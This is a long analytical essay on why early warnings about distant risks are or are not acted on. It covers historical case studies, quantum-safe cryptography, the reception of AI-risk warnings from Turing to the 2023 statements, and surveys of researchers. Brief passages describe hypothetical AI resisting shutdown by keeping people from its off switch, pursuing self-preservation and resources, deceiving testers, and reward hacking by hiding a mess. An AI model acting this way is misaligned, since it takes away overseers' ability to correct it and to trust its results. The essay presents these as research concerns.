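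The first two criteria carry 30 of the 44 points of weight, so the ranking depends mostly on them. A formula converted years into a rating: 2.75 for no advance action, 7.1 for ten years and 9.6 for twenty. Suppose people act ten years ahead in a case rated 4 for feedback, 6 for complexity, 7 for novelty, 8 for severity, 5 for scientific concern and 7 for specificity. Its score is (20 × 7.1 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 6 + 3 × 7 + 2 × 8 + 2 × 5 + 2 × 7) / 44, or 6.2. Acting twenty years ahead would raise the score to 7.3, higher than that of any case in the survey. Raising the severity rating from 8 to 10 would add less than 0.1.

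The formula is much less sensitive to differences in lead time beyond twenty years. A warning fifty years ahead could score at most 0.2 more than one twenty years ahead, although the earlier warning might come before anyone in the field had started their career.

Leo Szilard's efforts to control nuclear research, which AI Impacts had already studied and used for comparison, scored 7.24. Asilomar, the other comparison case, scored 5.70. Korzekwa could score 19 new cases, and 11 of them scored higher than Asilomar. The highest, at 7.11, was early action on antibiotic resistance, and the lowest, at 3.22, was the American response to a supposed Soviet lead in missiles in the late 1950s. AI Impacts found no clear new example of a prescient action, though it thought six cases might prove to be examples after more research.

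Small differences between these scores mean very little. Rating a case one point higher on feedback would add 0.23 to its score, more than the gap between antibiotic resistance and Szilard. Korzekwa made a low and a high estimate for each case, and the high estimate was on average 80% larger than the low one. At that average, a case with a low estimate of 4.5 would have a high estimate of 8.1, so it could belong well below Asilomar or well above Szilard. AI Impacts called the ratings "highly subjective", and no second person rated the cases.

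The scores, including Szilard's 7.24, measure how closely a person's position resembled that of somebody worried about AI decades ahead, not whether the person succeeded. AI Impacts wanted to know whether people rarely solve problems so early because they rarely try or because they try and fail. Many of the possible cases it looked into turned out not to involve long-range preparation, which gives some support to the idea that people rarely try. The geochemist Clair Patterson campaigned against leaded petrol when the lead was already in the air. A disaster like the one at the Fukushima nuclear plant was unlikely in any one year but could have happened at any time. Programmers could fix the year 2000 problem, in which computers might misread the date, without starting long beforehand. But a researcher with half an hour per case would also miss many obscure failed attempts.

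### Learning before the danger arrives

AI Impacts found that people had usually been able to learn as they prepared, though it had expected some of its cases to offer little feedback. The average rating for lack of feedback was only 3.8, and no case scored above 7. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina could draw on earlier hurricanes. Switzerland planned its National Redoubt, a system of defences in the Alps, after seeing which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' conflicts.

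AI Impacts offered two interpretations. Feedback may be common in all sorts of situations, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect some too. Or AI may be a rare exception, as argued by people who think there will be only one chance to get control of a highly capable system right.

Both could be partly true. Developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but a system that can deceive its testers may fail in ways that weaker ones never did. Early failures would help a norm form even if their technical lessons did not carry over to stronger systems, because developers could see which colleagues delayed a release or reported a fault.

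### Five conditions for self-governance

Jia Yuan Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), looked for cases where private actors had agreed, with little government involvement, to limit a risk to other people. Loke, a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, spent one or two hours on each of 20 leads. Seven seemed somewhat similar to AI development, and Loke found enough information to use six of them. Loke judged the nuclear physicists' secrecy and Asilomar the most successful, and both had nearly all of five favourable conditions.

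One condition is that the risk seems real to the people being asked to act. The war made it seem real to the physicists. In biology, the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed made officials and the public more aware of biological weapons. Later attempts at restraint usually followed a well-publicised experiment whose results could be used in an attack as well as in medicine. Loke thought nanotechnology had lacked anything comparable.

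Another factor is the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning the threat of government regulation, which was a large part of the motive at Asilomar. After 2001, new American terrorism laws and a 2004 report on dangerous biological research suggested that more regulation might follow, and Loke thinks this encouraged journals, synthetic biologists and DNA manufacturers to write their own rules. The threat works only if people believe it, and AI researchers had little reason to fear regulation of AGI while it seemed far away, because a government is unlikely to draft laws about a technology it regards as science fiction.

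The threat is not always necessary, since Szilard's campaign seems to have worked without it. Government involvement also doesn't always make the rules stricter. Companies that made DNA to order had agreed on standards for screening their customers and orders before the US Department of Health and Human Services published guidance. Loke noted with surprise that this guidance was weaker than either of the private standards.

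A small field also helps. Szilard could contact many of the influential physicists personally, and four companies controlled 80% of the market for synthetic DNA. Martin Rees thought the field's small size had made agreement easier at the time of Asilomar, and wrote in 2004 that a voluntary consensus would be "far harder to achieve today". Loke suggested that the whole AI community might be too large for self-governance, but that the much smaller group trying to build AGI might manage it.

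The remaining conditions are support from gatekeepers and from scientists with strong credentials. Journals were the gatekeepers for the physicists. In the DNA business, large pharmaceutical companies pressed their suppliers to screen orders, because the public and regulators could more easily hold a well-known drug company to account. Synthetic biologists had no such gatekeeper, and their effort failed. At least a few eminent scientists must support the effort, but they do not all have to agree, since some opposed the Asilomar recommendations.

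Some of these conditions improve as a technology gets closer, but others get worse. The danger becomes easier to believe and the threat of regulation more credible, but the field also grows and attracts money. AI researchers may have been few enough to agree on rules early on, but hardly any of them saw a need then, and by the time many did, the field may have been too large.

Loke warned against reading too much into six cases, many of them from biotechnology. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. Because the two most successful efforts had nearly all the conditions in their favour, they can't show which one was essential. The cases are also a poor guide to why self-governance occurs, because somebody attempted it in all six. To learn what prompts an attempt, Loke would have needed to include dangerous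 technologies whose developers never tried.

### Making a distant risk seem real

Loke's main practical suggestion was to connect distant dangers from AI with present ones, such as privacy breaches and biased algorithms. If abstract arguments rarely move people, pointing to problems they can already see might work better.

Readers of the study published two objections. The first was that the cases show a risk must seem plausible, but not that linking it to smaller present harms is the best way to make it seem so. Nuclear bombs and engineered germs are violent and dramatic, so the same cases might favour talking about the worst outcomes. The second was that the link must be genuine. One genuine similarity is that people who cannot see how a system reaches its decisions may miss bias in a program that advises on parole today, and dangerous goals in a far more capable system later. But if campaigners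 gloss over the differences, careful listeners will stop trusting them, and others may neglect problems that have no present equivalent.

The second objection is more useful in practice because it separates good links from bad ones. The first objection correctly limits what Loke can claim, but the dramatic examples do not show that dramatic language works either, since physicists had heard talk of atomic explosives for decades before they restrained themselves.

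Loke also advised people to be ready for a triggering event, meaning an accident, experiment or political shock that makes a predicted risk seem real. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists such events from several industries, and the size of the response often has little to do with the harm. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 confirmed a prediction about chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons, and governments agreed to phase them out two years later. Opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in many European countries after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep and mad cow disease spread to people, though neither event had much to do with modified crops. COVID-19 killed millions, and some people suspected that it had escaped from a laboratory, yet at the end of 2023 AI Impacts knew of no significant change in policy on risky virus research.

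A list of this kind can't prove that the events caused the policies. For example, regulators were already tightening nuclear safety rules before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But the list does suggest that people who wait for an accident to support their case can't count on others to draw the right lesson from it.

### Penicillin and quantum computers

One of the highest-scoring cases in the 2020 survey, Alexander Fleming's warning about penicillin resistance, shows what early preparation can look like. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Fleming, who discovered penicillin, worried about a time when anyone could buy the drug in a shop. He feared that "the ignorant man may easily underdose himself" and make his microbes resistant by exposing them to too little penicillin to kill them.

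Antibiotic resistance became a worldwide problem, so Fleming was right about the danger. AI Impacts thought people had generally taken his judgement seriously, but could not tell what effect the warning had. The restraint he wanted would have been hard to organise because millions of patients and doctors would have had to use the drug properly, and each could gain from careless use while the harm spread to everybody. The case is still easier than AGI in one respect, because penicillin already existed and people could learn from its use as they tried to limit resistance.

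Preparation for quantum computers began before any existed that could break widely used encryption. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, but that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could. Researchers held a conference on alternatives in 2006, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology approved the first standards for them in August 2024. AI Impacts gave a score of 6.80 to Open Quantum Safe, a project that develops encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

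Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, began preparing in 2019 and in 2022 turned on quantum-resistant encryption for all the sites it serves (Cloudflare, 2026). InfoQ (2025) reported that 29% of the human web traffic Cloudflare measured was using it at the start of 2025. The share reached 52% that year, according to Cloudflare, and was above 65% by April 2026. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*, which also counts automated traffic, gives 57.3% for the third quarter of 2026, up from 32.0% a year earlier.

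Organisations have been much slower to replace their digital certificates, which prove that a website or program is what it claims to be. DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates, commissioned a survey of 1,001 IT and security decision makers in the United States, Britain and Australia. In it, 87% of organisations were planning, testing or introducing quantum-resistant methods, but only 7% had them on most of their certificates, up two percentage points from a year before. More than half expected someone to break today's encryption within five years. DigiCert has an interest in making companies feel late, but its figures are a good example of people believing a warning and still not acting on it.

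Part of the explanation is that a quantum computer that is still years away threatens encrypted messages sooner than it threatens certificates. A spy can record a message today and decrypt it when the machine arrives, so better encryption is useful now. Nobody can forge a certificate until the machine exists, and Cloudflare points out that replacing certificates too early takes effort and adds no protection. Cloudflare could also switch on better encryption by default, without asking each customer to do anything, while an organisation replacing its certificates has to find its old keys, wait for its suppliers and turn off the older methods, which can take years.

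There is now less time to switch to post-quantum cryptography than many expected. Forecasts had typically put a quantum computer able to break common encryption in 2035 or later, but in spring 2026 Google announced a much faster method of attack, and another group, Oratomic, estimated that a surprisingly small machine would be enough. Google and Cloudflare both aim to finish the switch by 2029. In June an American executive order (Federal Register, 2026) called for guidance requiring federal agencies to change how their most important systems exchange encryption keys by the end of 2030 and how those systems sign documents and software by the end of 2031. Some companies may be exaggerating their progress. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* quotes a consultant who accuses several large organisations of "quantum signalling".

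The success with encryption is only partly relevant to AI, because nobody had to stop building quantum computers. Engineers built a defence that a few large companies could deliver to everyone else, whereas a safety norm may require developers to give up something they want. Quantum computing researchers began to show some restraint of that kind, by withholding results, when the danger seemed years away instead of decades. Google gave a mathematical proof that it had a new method but did not publish the method, and Oratomic deliberately left out important details. Commercial secrecy may have played a part in these decisions.

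### The warnings nobody remembers

In 2013, JonahS, a researcher working for MIRI, was developing the objection that nobody could know what to do about AI so far in advance. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (JonahS, 2013) announced the project. In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman listed historical predictions that had guided people's actions ten or more years ahead. He warned that many were famous because they had been prescient or influential, so the ratio of successes to failures was "almost meaningless". JonahS thought that was too strong and replied that the project would not simply count successes.

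The more groundless warnings people forget, the more reliable early warnings seem. Suppose experts make 100 early warnings, 10 sound and 90 groundless. If historians remember 8 of the sound ones and 9 of the groundless ones, a later researcher will find 17 cases and conclude that nearly half of early warnings are sound, when only a tenth were. AI Impacts' list contains only two obvious failures of prediction: *The Population Bomb*, a book that forecast disaster from overpopulation, and preparations for a religious apocalypse. We can infer almost nothing from that about how often early warnings fail.

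Shulman thought that differences between the successes and failures could still be informative. This is a fair defence of Loke's approach, but the comparison requires enough failures, including warnings that deserved to fail. Neither Loke nor AI Impacts had a systematic record of warnings that proved groundless. Compiling one would be difficult, because a warning that prompts people to prevent a disaster can later look like a false alarm.

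The comparisons also miss quiet successes. Loke looked for specific campaigns and acknowledged that this probably left out industries where self-governance had developed gradually. A researcher who drops a dangerous experiment after talking to a colleague may leave no record. The two comparisons also share their best-documented cases, Szilard and Asilomar, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had used independent sets of cases.

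## How warnings about AI were received from 1950 to 2023

AI is a single case, but people recorded warnings about it, and the replies, long before anyone knew which would prove right. People rebutted the earliest warnings or didn't respond to them. By 2016 many AI researchers were listening politely, and in 2023 some of the most honoured researchers issued their own warnings, but very few people gave anything up at any stage.

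### Turing, Wiener and Good

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing argued that machines might one day think. Burden and colleagues recount that he admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments, but thought conjectures did no harm as long as people kept them apart from proved facts. He considered the objection that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope they are impossible. He called this putting one's head in the sand, and thought people who felt that way needed consolation more than a refutation. In a talk in Manchester the next year, he said that we should eventually expect machines to take control. Only a handful of electronic computers existed then, and his listeners were not doing anything that his warning would have required them to stop.

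Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published a warning to his fellow scientists in the journal *Science* in 1960. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his fear that "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer" as machines improve. His examples included a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Wiener reasoned that a machine might act too fast for people to correct it, so they should make sure beforehand that they had given it the purpose they really wanted.

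Samuel published a refutation in *Science* four months after Wiener's warning. He argued that a machine has no will and does only what follows from its program and its programmer's intentions. This missed Wiener's point, since a machine needs no will to pursue a badly chosen purpose. But it was a reasonable description of the programs of 1960, and Samuel kept improving his own. He had heard the warning and thought it was wrong, which explains his response without appeal to reputation or competition.

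I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, supplied the argument behind many later warnings. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wanted the machine to be docile, but he opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early, which gave readers who believed all of it as much reason to hurry as to hold back.

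### The years of failed promises

Warnings continued after Good. In 1979 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described how hard it would be to control machines smarter than people, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. In 1987 Mitchell Waldrop proposed "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in *AI Magazine*, which AI researchers read. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to overtake humans and welcomed it, because he thought of them as humanity's children. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that superhuman machines might cause human extinction. Despite these warnings, the people building AI started no research programme on control and wrote no rules.

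A common explanation for why AI researchers dismissed warnings is that earlier hype had embarrassed them. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, but they came nowhere near it. The British government cut funding for AI research after a scathing official review in 1973. A second boom, in programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, collapsed in the late 1980s. Researchers who needed grants learned to promise less, and some stopped using the term "artificial intelligence" for their work. A colleague who warned that machines would outthink people sounded much like those who had boasted of it, since both assumed that such machines were coming.

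Failed predictions about AI explain researchers' silence about its dangers after 1973 better than their silence before then. In 1965 researchers had few failed predictions to be embarrassed about. Anyone who accepted Simon's forecast expected human-level machines within a normal career, yet these optimists did not prepare, so their inaction cannot be explained by the technology seeming far off either. Like Samuel, they apparently believed that the machines were coming but not that they would be dangerous.

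### An institute outside the field

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no university post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its official mission until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Like Good, the founders first responded to the danger by trying to build the machine properly. They later switched from building AI to studying how to make it safe, and in 2013 the organisation became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

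Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom treated an advanced AI as an agent that picks whichever action best serves its goal. Bostrom imagined one whose goal was to make paperclips. It would have reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal would give a machine reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom called this "instrumental convergence".

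An off switch is harder to add than it sounds. If designers assign being switched off a lower value than the machine expects from carrying on, the machine has a reason to keep people away from the switch, and if they assign it a higher value, the machine has a reason to make people press it. Designers can try to make the two values equal, but then the machine can gamble recklessly, because it loses nothing by being switched off when a gamble goes badly. Burden and colleagues take this argument from a later paper by MIRI researchers, who had found no satisfactory solution.

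The institute mostly reached readers of online forums and a few wealthy donors, including Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Academics largely stayed away. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until recently most academics considered this work "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI systems work internally, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

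They also had intellectual reasons to doubt the warnings. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know, do not obviously maximise anything, so an intelligent machine need not either. Nobody could settle whether this argument applied to AI systems until there were some to test. Even the astronomer Martin Rees, who took many other dangers to humanity seriously, wrote in *Our Final Century* that Vinge and others who made similar predictions were at or beyond "the visionary fringe". About nine years later, Rees was helping Huw Price plan the Cambridge research centre.

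### The AAAI panel

The first organised response from within the profession came in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He appointed a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975.

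The panel reported that August that its members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and they suggested explaining to the public why scientists thought the radical outcomes unlikely. Smalley had wanted to calm people about nanotechnology for similar reasons, but the AAAI panel was much more courteous.

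The biologists had come to Asilomar to decide when to resume experiments they had already stopped, whereas the AI researchers had no experiments to stop, and in their report they did not ask anyone to change what they were doing. They also left the size of the risk vague. A panellist who thought there was a 1% chance of losing control of AI could honestly have described herself as sceptical, yet by Price's argument about catastrophes a 1% chance would have called for substantial preparation. The panel's one lasting effect was a study that Horvitz set up at Stanford University in 2014 to examine AI's effects on society for a hundred years.

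### From Superintelligence to Puerto Rico

Stuart Russell was harder to dismiss than Yudkowsky or Bostrom because he had co-written the standard AI textbook. He raised the danger on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013. In April 2014 he wrote a newspaper article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, among others. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared that summer and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. In October Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

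Krueger, who was entering the field at the time, published a memoir of these years in 2026. He remembers colleagues dismissing Bostrom's book as philosophy. Russell's credentials helped less than Krueger had hoped, because Krueger's colleagues associated Russell with an older style of AI that did not rely on machine learning. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, had begun to produce striking results in 2012. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had championed it for years while others neglected it, and Krueger recalls all three playing down the danger. The results that made powerful AI more plausible had also just vindicated the researchers whose opinions now counted most, which made them reluctant to hear that this success was a problem.

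In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded the year before, held a meeting in Puerto Rico. The meeting brought researchers from universities and companies together with people who had worried about AI for years, and excluded journalists. Participants then published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, so a researcher could evidently sign without sharing Bostrom's fears.

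After the letter, Musk gave the institute $10 million, much of which it divided among 37 research projects. Academics could now get grants for a subject that had previously put their reputations at risk. The letter had not asked developers to slow down, and none did. At the end of the year, Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, partly because they feared that somebody else would build AGI and use it badly. Szilard had likewise hoped to keep fission results from Germany while urging his own side to work faster.

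### Mars and the cleaning robot

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which became the sceptics' best-known line. The comparison implies that the problem is far off and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. It also rests on the assumption that a solution will come quickly once people need one. Russell replied that people were already investing heavily in the journey to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

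In 2016 six researchers, most of them at Google and OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which answered the claim that there was nothing to work on. They described five ways a machine learning system might do harm by accident, using a cleaning robot as an example.

| Problem | How the robot might fail |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it |
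| Reward hacking | It earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering the mess up |
| Scalable oversight | Its owner cannot check every decision, and it throws away a phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It learns to clean offices and then uses the same methods on a factory floor |

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller trace several of these problems to the philosophers. The broken vase is a small version of the paperclip factory, and supervising a busy robot is a small version of supervising a superintelligence. A reader could take the vase problem seriously without accepting the factory scenario. This helped AI safety enter ordinary machine learning research, and a leading machine learning conference held its first workshop on safety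 that year.

Krueger noticed the change in how people treated him. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and told him about their own work on computer vision or neural networks. He felt that they took him for a cult member and wanted to change the subject politely. Bengio had moved from calling the concern nonsense to thinking a few people should probably study it. Safety had become one specialty among many, so everyone else could leave it to the specialists.

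### Twenty-three principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar. The participants debated a long list of proposed principles and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. One urged teams developing AI to cooperate so that they would not cut corners on safety. Another cautioned against assuming any upper limit on what AI might eventually do, in contrast to the AAAI panel's scepticism eight years earlier. Thousands of people later signed the principles.

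Biologists had specified in 1975 which experiments needed an airlock, and the NIH could withdraw grants from anyone who ignored its rules. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 called on developers to avoid cutting corners on safety but did not define corner-cutting, so a developer could not easily tell whether a rival had done it. The principles gave researchers some idea of what their colleagues approved of, but little idea of what they would do. Later that year, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, publicly dismissed the danger from AI.

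It is hard to find anything a company did differently because of the principles. By early 2021 Nathan and Hyams had spoken to AI researchers about who governed their work. One told them that "self-governance is the only thing that seems to be happening", and thought most technical AI researchers would oppose any governance of their research.

### The two statements of 2023

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, introduced millions of people to AI that could converse and write. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI announced the more capable GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Russell, Bengio and Musk.

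This was the first of the well-known statements to ask developers to give up something specific by a set time. The heads of the leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, did not sign, and none of the three companies announced a pause. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he did not present this as a commitment. In July Musk announced his own new AI company.

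Berg and several others who signed the 1974 call for a moratorium worked in the field they wanted to pause, and they promised to defer the experiments themselves. Most people who signed the 2023 letter, by contrast, could not train a system larger than GPT-4, so they were asking others to stop. Each company also had to consider what its rivals would do with a six-month head start, and the letter included no way to check whether they had paused.

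The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published the other statement on 30 May. In one 22-word sentence, the signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of all three companies signed. Bengio also signed, as did Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. LeCun did not sign. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio for the same line of research, so their disagreement was not due to one side knowing the technology better.

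Company leaders signed the May statement, which made no specific demands of them, but not the one that called for a six-month pause. The May statement may still have made it easier for engineers to mention worries about extinction at work without seeming eccentric, because their chief executives had voiced the same worries in public. Governments also responded. At a summit in Britain that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks.

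### How the safety community passed on its ideas

By the time of these statements, people worried about AI's long-term dangers had their own careers, funders and meeting places. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described them in a 2024 ethnography as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The community drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and on longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

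Ahmed presented the work at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), which lists the four activities the group examined: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The ethnography includes an imagined example of a typical path, in which a computer science student who wants to do good joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates online. She takes a job at a technology company building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. She has learned from one network what to worry about, which career to choose and whose research to trust.

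Funding helped the AI safety community grow. In 2022 a fund linked to the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave large sums to AI safety projects. The fund closed when his exchange failed that November, but the community survived. Its members already worked at companies, universities and policy organisations, where they could keep influencing the debate.

According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found that the community relied heavily on trust and personal reputation, and they worried that its members might all come to think alike. To counter this, the paper proposes a code of conduct under which researchers would publish their research materials and disclose attempts to find flaws in a result.

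Cooperative rules are supposed to arise in close-knit groups whose members meet repeatedly. The safety community fitted that description well, but most people who built AI did not belong to it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that only 21% of 111 AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, a term from the community's vocabulary. Ahmed and colleagues studied no other group in the same depth, so their ethnography does not show whether this community was more closed than others. Nor does it show whether the community's beliefs are true, since people can learn a sound idea from their friends as easily as a bad one.

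### Safety and ethics

Researchers in AI ethics were already worried about AI, but mostly about harms that existing systems cause, such as biased decisions and violations of privacy. They often competed with people worried about AGI, even though both groups wanted developers to be more careful. Some ethics researchers argue that speculation about extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Some safety researchers complain that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague for engineers to build into a system.

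Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers were. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to find 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified authors by the keywords in their papers and checked who had written together. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group. Chains of five or fewer collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, but would have connected 21.5% if the labels had been assigned at random.

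The division is real, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection between the two sides is fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between them. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from a few people writing many papers, as in other fields. Also, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both subjects, which is hard to reconcile with a complete separation. Co-authorship also misses researchers who read and cite each other without writing together.

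In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found a good deal of common ground. Both sides worried about systems that nobody can inspect, results that nobody can reproduce and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think open confrontation can be useful when it exposes how each side decides who counts as doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which Gieryn called boundary work. But they warn that careless or personal attacks confuse newcomers and discourage people with mixed or uncertain views.

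The argument that one concern crowds out the other is hard to test. The number of papers on the two subjects together rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so the subjects were not competing for a fixed amount of research. Space on a newspaper's front page and a minister's time are more limited. In March 2023 several prominent ethics researchers criticised the letter calling for a pause because they thought it distracted from harms that companies were already causing. The letter therefore lost support among people who had spent years asking AI companies to show more restraint.

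### What insiders and critics say went wrong

In 2022, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, gave one reason why concern about AGI spreads slowly among researchers. Those who become more worried, he argued, usually do not tell their colleagues, because they fear sounding strange or seeming to attack their own field, and because scientists are not used to choosing research by its distant consequences. He added that researchers need to make AI sound important, but sound like science fiction writers if they describe concretely where it might lead.

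Others in the same discussion disagreed. One thought nobody had explained the danger clearly enough. Another suspected that people do not want to understand an argument that makes their job look harmful. Bensinger replied that dozens of introductions to the subject already existed, and that researchers could discuss AGI far more than they did without coming close to having to resign. His case against pay as the explanation is persuasive, at least for academics in 2022. The number of introductions is weaker evidence, since they may all have had the same gaps.

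Krueger's memories do not fit Bensinger's account very well. Researchers who were secretly worried would have had little to fear from telling a stranger who worked on AI safety, yet the people Krueger met seemed uninterested. Similarly, a senior AI researcher told Nathan and Hyams that he would rather live in a world where he could "just not think about that stuff at all", because he found policy boring and distressing. They call this the "engineering mindset", a curiosity about how things work that leaves little room for other questions. Technical work also gives quick feedback and better pay.

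Transformer, an online publication about AI, places more of the blame on the safety community. Many of its members skipped conferences and journals and published on their own forums, where established researchers seldom looked. According to Krueger, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. Some academics complained that newcomers kept rediscovering published methods. The community also depended on a few donors. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on work related to advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

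Academics had treated AI safety as disreputable for years, so people who cared about it built their own institutions, which gave academics another reason to stay away. Cold fusion researchers had a similar experience. But safety researchers had partly chosen to avoid peer review, and that choice became harder to excuse after 2016, by which time mainstream conferences had begun to accept their work.

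In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) think the problem lies in what the community chose to worry about. They would like policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public, and only 3% of the researchers they surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry. On this view, most researchers heard the warning and reasonably ranked it below other problems. That may be an accurate account of researchers' opinions, but a danger can rank low on most people's lists and still deserve rules, as the biologists' private estimates before Asilomar suggest.

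All these witnesses have a stake in the answer. Bensinger and Krueger had spent years trying to persuade the field, and it is more comfortable to think that people were afraid or incurious than that they had considered the argument and found it weak. The critics are competing for the same attention. Krueger also wrote his memoir after Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds, which makes earlier indifference look stranger than it may have seemed at the time. His account is reliable evidence of what people would say to a safety researcher in person, but not of how many researchers were privately worried. The AAAI report and Ng's joke confirm that scepticism was respectable.

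Nathan and Hyams faced the same limit. Their interviewees had many ideas about governing dangerous research, but tended to describe themselves as exceptions among colleagues who did not care. Scientists may care more than they admit to one another, which would be pluralistic ignorance, or the colleagues may really have been indifferent and the people who agreed to an interview unusual. Fifteen interviews could not show which was true, and Nathan and Hyams did not claim that they could.

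## What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys can reach thousands of AI researchers, including those who would avoid the questions at a conference. Over the eight years covered by the longest series, researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner. Their stated concern also grew, but by less than the best-known figures suggest, and their answers depend a good deal on the wording of the questions.

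### The expected date

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, each time asking people who have published at leading AI conferences almost the same questions. Respondents estimate when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also estimate the chance that advanced AI will lead to human extinction or something comparably bad.

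| Wave | Researchers | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

AI Impacts published the latest wave of its survey in September 2026, announcing the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported many of the details. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

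In 2016, surveyed AI researchers estimated that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away. In 2024, they estimated 18 years. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

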